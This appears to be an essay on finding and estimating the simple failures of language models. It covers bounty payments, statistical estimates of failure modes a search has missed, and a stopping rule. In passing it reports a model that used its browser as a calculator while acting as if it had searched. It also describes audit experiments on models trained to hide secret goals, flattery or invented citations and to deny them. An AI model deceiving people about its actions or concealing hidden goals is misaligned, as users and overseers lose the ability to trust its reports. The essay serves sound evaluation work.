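| Report | *n* | *f* | *h* | Reach and harm | Bonus | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the wrong due date on an invoice | 10,000 | 30% | $5 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| Recommends hiring a van to move a lamp | 2,000 | 20% | $30 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $3,200 |
| Cannot recall an obscure fact in reverse | 1,000 | 100% | $0.10 | $10 | $2,000 | $2,010 |
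| Miscounts the r's in "strawberry", already known | 5,000 | 80% | $0.01 | $4 | $0 | $4 |

The rule pays almost nothing for repeating a famous joke and a lot for the dull mistake about invoices. The bonus is necessary for failures like the reversal curse, which is one of the most informative on record but rarely affected anyone in ordinary use. A payment based only on reach and harm would have been $10 for reporting it.

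### How people could game it

The easiest way to collect extra bonuses is to report one failure mode as several. A person who finds the mistake about due dates could report it separately for invoices, receipts, contracts and six other documents, and claim nine bonuses totaling $18,000. The company could pay one bonus and hold back the rest until it has repaired the first failure. If the repair also fixes the other eight, they probably had the same cause. For software, HackerOne's *Severity* suggests a useful addition: a single bonus for someone who maps all the places where a flaw appears. This gives people a reason to put everything they know in one report.

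People could also exaggerate how often a failure occurs. Suppose the mistake about due dates appears on 30% of the reporter's own prompts, but only on 2% of ordinary questions about invoices. The payment for reach and harm should then be $100 instead of $1,500. The company can estimate the real rate from a random sample of real prompts, with users' permission. But it also has a reason to keep its estimates low, so it should publish them or let an outside panel review them.

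A fixed threshold rewards people for resubmitting the same failure. OpenAI pays for some attacks only if they work at least half the time. If a company tested this with ten runs, a failure with a true rate of 30% would pass 15% of the time, and someone could resubmit it until it did. A payment that rises gradually with *f* removes most of the benefit of resubmitting, provided that the company pools the results of all the runs.

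Reporters can exaggerate the harm a flaw would cause by telling a story about it. For example, a reporter might claim that a wrong date could lead to bankruptcy. Using a language model to rate the reports may not help, since *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of 4,281 bounty reports, concludes that narratives can mislead models about severity. A fixed table of costs, such as $5 for a late-payment fee, leaves less room for exaggeration.

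The worst problem may be the number of reports. In October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). It had already changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour quality over volume (ThaiCERT, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, 2026). A bounty for wrong answers would be even more vulnerable to invalid reports, because anyone can have a program generate thousands of questions and submit every answer that looks odd.

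A refundable deposit would discourage this. If 1% of someone's reports are valid and a valid one earns $2,000, each report is worth $20 on average. If the company took a $25 deposit and kept it when a report was invalid, that person would lose about $5 per report. But a deposit would also discourage a bookkeeper with one real failure to report, who is the kind of newcomer the programme needs. HackerOne's *Reputation* explains that the company limits how many reports people can file after their record gets worse. Similarly, a company could accept each person's first few reports without a deposit and ask for one only after several have proved invalid.

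## Estimating what a search has missed and deciding when to stop

When people stop finding new failures, there may be few left, or everyone may be looking in the same places. An evaluator can't count undiscovered failures, but three formulas estimate how common or numerous they are. Each formula depends on an assumption that tests of language models often violate. Evaluators can also plant known flaws in a model and count how many a search finds.

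### When every test passes

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and the model answers all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so a higher rate would require unusual luck. In general, *n* clean tests put the failure rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than about

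3/*n*

The approximation works well when *n* is above 30. If people use the product 10 million times a month, a failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 failures a month. If one of the *n* tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If all 1,000 prompts involve printed invoices, a model that misreads every handwritten one will still pass. If 2% of real invoices are handwritten, the model will fail 200,000 times in 10 million uses.

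The tests must also be independent. Ten runs of 100 prompts produce 1,000 answers, but the best models tend to fail a prompt on every run or on none. The answers then count as closer to 100 independent tests, which gives a limit of 3%.

The estimate also depends on how many failures the judge notices. Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If a judge recognises only 60% of wrong answers, 1,000 tests in which the judge finds no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.5%.

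OpenAI has come close to drawing such a sample before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They looked for banned content and deceptive behaviour, but the sampling would work for any failure that a judge can recognise. The method revealed "calculator hacking" in an earlier release, GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

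The team then predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test set-up and the real product. Real prompts are therefore not enough if the model's tools or settings differ from those users have.

The team also set a more cautious upper limit than 3/*n* on the rate of any new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the limit for each kind is 0.003%, or roughly 20/*n*. Evaluators outside the company can't sample its private conversations, but the team also tried making predictions from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Those predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average,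 compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data.

### The chance that the next test shows something new

Most searches find some failures, so an evaluator also needs to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new failure mode. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, answers this with

*f*₁/*n*

where *n* is the number of random tests and *f*₁ is the number of failure modes that appeared exactly once. If 2,000 tests reveal 40 failure modes and 12 of them appeared once, the estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

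This works because any of the 2,000 tests could have come last. The last test would have revealed a new failure mode only if no other test had shown it, which is true of 12 of the tests, or 0.6%. At that rate, the evaluator should expect to run about 167 more tests to find the next new mode, and people would run into unrecorded failure modes about 60,000 times in 10 million uses.

A related formula estimates that at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) modes are still unfound, where *f*₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. With 12 modes seen once and six seen twice, at least about 12 remain unfound.

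Ecologists use these estimates to work out how many species remain undiscovered, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought them to fuzzing. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images. Each "species" was a path an input could take through the code, together with whether the input caused a crash.

| Time | Inputs tried | Routes found | Routes seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new route |
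|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,090 | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

No input crashed the program. Because any crash would have counted as a new species, the last column also estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. This estimate is more informative than the time since the last discovery, which fluctuated by a factor of up to 10,000.

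The estimate of the number of routes remaining was less accurate. After one day, it implied about 5,200 routes in total, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. Böhme also notes that all such claims cover only the inputs the fuzzer can produce. Similarly, an evaluator who draws prompts from an ability grid learns how likely the next prompt from that grid is to reveal something new, but learns nothing about rows missing from the grid.

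The Good-Turing estimate can be far off in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a proven margin of error, which is about 11 percentage points for 2,000 tests at 95% confidence. That margin covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually much smaller. But if the expected number of failure modes seen exactly once is 12, the number an evaluator actually sees could easily be anywhere from 6 to 19 by chance.

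The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides failures into modes. Suppose two of the 12 are "miscounts eggs" and "miscounts mugs". If the evaluator merges them into "miscounts objects", they become one mode seen twice, and the estimate drops from 0.6% to 0.5% even though the model hasn't changed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities into 78 finer categories increased the estimated share of cases with too little data. Evaluators should therefore write down their rule for grouping failures before they start.

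### Checking the estimate more than once

An evaluator who recalculates after every batch of tests and stops as soon as the figure looks low enough tends to stop after a lucky batch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it.

The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a test revealing a new failure mode is below 10%. The money grows by 5% after each test that reveals no new mode and shrinks by 45% after each test that does. If the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler at best breaks even on average, so the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. An evaluator who waits for $20 can therefore stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.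 This takes 62 tests if none reveals a new mode, and each new mode adds about 13 more.

The full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times, because early tests reveal many new modes and a gambler who bet everything from the start would lose nearly all of it.

The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions in which people had used coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and a program grouped them into 538 modes. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of another session revealing a new failure mode was below 10%. Long coding sessions offer many ways to fail, so a set of short questions may need fewer tests.

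Letting a cheaper judge label most sessions reduced the number of careful labels from 3,045 to 896, but the evaluator then had to run 8,943 sessions. This is worthwhile when running the model costs much less than having a person check its work.

### What two teams can estimate together

Suppose two teams test the same model independently. One finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team has found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it is equally good at finding everything else, its 15 modes are a quarter of the total, so there are 60. In general,

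total = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of modes on both. The teams have found 30 different modes between them, which leaves 30 unfound.

Ecologists call this capture-recapture, because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version for small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which lowers the estimated total here to 55. It also describes how Eick and colleagues first applied the method to software by treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. They used it on 13 review sessions but could not check the results, because nobody knew how many defects there were.

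The formula assumes that a failure mode one team has found is no easier for the other team to find than any other mode. This is probably false for expert evaluators, since they read the same papers and have similar ideas about what is worth testing. Suppose the model has 60 failure modes that either team might think to test, and another 60 that neither would. The two lists would look the same as before, and the estimate would still be 60 when the true total is 120. It would still be 60 if there were 600 modes that neither team would consider, because the formula only estimates how many modes evaluators like these can find.

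The estimate can be too low even if every failure mode has some chance of discovery. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 20 conspicuous modes and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 obscure ones. On average, each team will find 18 modes, and ten will be on both lists. The estimated total is then about 32, which suggests that six modes remain unfound, when 74 actually do.

Other mistakes raise the estimate. If one team tests only text and the other only pictures, their lists will hardly overlap. The same happens if the teams describe one failure mode in different words, or if many of the reported failures are false. An evaluator should correct these problems first, then treat the result as a minimum. Two lists from experts are more likely to have the same gaps, so comparing an expert list with one from customers or bookkeepers is more informative.

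### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Counting failures loses some information, because a single test usually won't distinguish a prompt that fails on one run in 100 from one that never fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the probability that each prompt produces a particular bad output, either by running the prompt many times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens.

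They found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows. Suppose only one prompt in *n* has a probability above *Q*(*n*). Then −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The researchers fit this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a small sample and extend it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails 0.01% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time. The values of −log *Q* are 9.21 and 6.91, so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log *Q* by 0.75. If that trend continues, −log *Q* will be 5.18 for 10,000 prompts and 3.89 for 100,000, or failure rates of about 0.6% and 2%. The evaluator can thus predict that a larger set will contain a fairly unreliable prompt without having seen one.

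The team tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

This method works only if the prompts people send later resemble the ones in the test. The evaluator also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method could not have revealed the reversal curse to someone who had never thought of it. It may also work poorly for simple failures that are all or nothing, as nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's were on Humanity's First Exam. If prompts similar to the one that fails show no sign of the problem, there is no trend to extrapolate. The method suits failures that appear occasionally, such as an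 arithmetic slip on one run in 500.

### Planting flaws and seeing what comes back

The estimates described so far can't show whether a search has a large blind spot. If one team plants flaws in a model and another searches for them without knowing what they are, the share that the second team finds directly measures how well the search works.

In 2025 Anthropic used this approach to test agents that look for hidden flaws. One agent investigated a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent identified the goal 13% of the time. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis and keep pursuing it. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, success rose to 42%. Separate runs helped because each could start with a different idea, much as separate test lists help people. Success rates may be lower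 on other models, because Anthropic had also used this one while developing the agent.

Another agent held hundreds of short conversations with each model instead of pursuing one theory. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

AuditBench lets researchers compare searches on a larger set of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3. They trained some copies on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the copies not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

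The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools they tried, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easier group, but on the harder group no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who tested a search only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how often it succeeds.

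### Do planted flaws resemble simple failures?

Most of these planted flaws don't resemble simple failures. A model trained to have a secret loyalty tries to hide it, which makes the flaw harder to find, whereas a model that miscounts mugs lacks an ability and hides nothing. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a short round of training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces inside a model than a flaw that emerges during ordinary training. Anthropic also warns that planted behaviours may not represent real ones. The share of planted flaws found in these experiments is therefore a poor estimate of the share of simple failures a search would find.

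An evaluator could plant simpler flaws. For example, a colleague could fine-tune a model to ignore "not" before a date, to miscount tables with more than 12 rows, and to make 18 other elementary mistakes. Suppose the search finds 12 of these 20 flaws, or 60%, and also finds 30 failure modes that nobody planted. If it is equally good at finding both kinds, there are about 50 unplanted failure modes in total, and about 20 are still unfound. With only 20 planted flaws, the 95% range for that total runs from 37 to 83. The colleague who chooses the flaws may also overlook the same kinds as the searchers. Asking people in other jobs to suggest flaws would reduce this problem.

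Evaluators can also test a search on old models, whose simple failures are real. For example, they could check whether a search of a 2023 model finds the reversal curse and the difficulty with counting letters. However, people who know about these failures will look for them, and a recent language model used as the searcher was probably trained on text about them. The test is fair only if the searcher has not encountered the failures before, which is easier to arrange for obscure ones.

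### Comparing two searches on the same budget

AuditBench also gives one of the few direct comparisons of search methods. The agent tried 13 sets of tools on the same models and could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Flaws identified |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Text for the target to continue, with a helper model writing many different openings | 58.0% |
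| Made-up user messages from the target, also with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Transcripts from an earlier automated search | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model mattered more than the tool. Without the helper, the tools in the second and third rows did no better than ordinary chat, and agents that could have the target continue a text never did so in two thirds of their investigations. But the 25,000 tokens did not include the tools' output, so agents with helpers could use more computing, and some of their advantage may come from trying more prompts.

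Extra information could also distract the agent. After reading the transcripts from the earlier search, it questioned the target about a third as often, and many of its questions were about theories from those transcripts. An evaluator who uses several search methods may therefore do better to run them separately and combine the results.

Jones and colleagues compared two models as writers of test prompts with the same computing budget. They assumed that Claude 3.5 Haiku could write 10 to 100 times as many prompts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet within that budget. Neither was always better at finding the riskiest prompt, and in one case Haiku won because it could write so many more. Forecasts from small samples picked the better writer 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts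 were right 79% of the time. A short trial of each method can therefore help an evaluator decide how to use the rest of the budget.

Williams and colleagues compared their replayed conversations with a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of banned content changed by at least half between models. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The two methods had unequal budgets, but the result suggests that difficult prompts are a poor guide to what ordinary users will see.

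None of these studies looked for simple failures. The comparison of AdaTest with CheckList came closest, but it counted failure cases instead of distinct failure modes. No published study seems to have given a grid, a fuzzer, a searching model and a crowd the same budget to test one current model, then counted the simple failure modes each found. An evaluator could run a small version of this comparison, with 20 hours for each method, and use the overlap between the four lists to estimate how many failure modes they all missed.

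### A stopping rule

A team needs to separate finding failures from measuring the failures that remain. Grids, searching models and crowds find failures well, but they don't sample prompts the way users do, so their results shouldn't go into the formulas for random tests. In the following rule, the team uses these methods to build a catalogue of known failure modes, then checks the catalogue against a random sample.

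1. Before testing, choose the highest acceptable chance, ε, that a use of the model reveals a failure mode outside the catalogue. Write down what makes two failures the same mode, and set a budget.
2. List the failures that would be unacceptable even once, such as confusing two doses of a medicine, and test each one deliberately. A random sample can't rule these out, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.
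3. Search with at least two methods that differ in who or what chooses the inputs. Add every confirmed failure mode to the catalogue.
4. Give a few people who have not seen the catalogue two days to find simple failures. If more than a fifth of the modes they find are missing from it, add those and return to step 3 with people or methods of a different kind.
5. Draw a fresh random sample of real prompts, run each one once in the actual product, and check every answer. Stop the search if no answer shows a failure mode outside the catalogue.
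6. If one does, add it, look for related failures, and draw a new and larger sample.

The samples must grow because every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The sizes below keep the total chance of wrongly passing under 5%, however many attempts the team makes.

| Attempt | Sample size | If ε is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.7/ε | 3,700 |
| Second | 4.4/ε | 4,400 |
| Third | 5.1/ε | 5,100 |
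| Each later one | 0.7/ε more than the last | 700 more |

For the invoice model, checking 3,700 answers at a minute each would take a person about 62 hours. If the checker notices only 80% of wrong answers in a trial, the first sample should contain about 4,600 prompts. The rule is strict, since a model whose true chance of producing a new failure is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would fail the first attempt about half the time. A team that doesn't have time for this can choose a higher ε or use the betting method, which allows some new failures.

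If the budget runs out first, the team should publish the limit it reached, along with the source of the prompts and the failure modes it found last. When the model or its settings change, the team can rerun the catalogue immediately, but it needs a new random sample before it can make the same claim.
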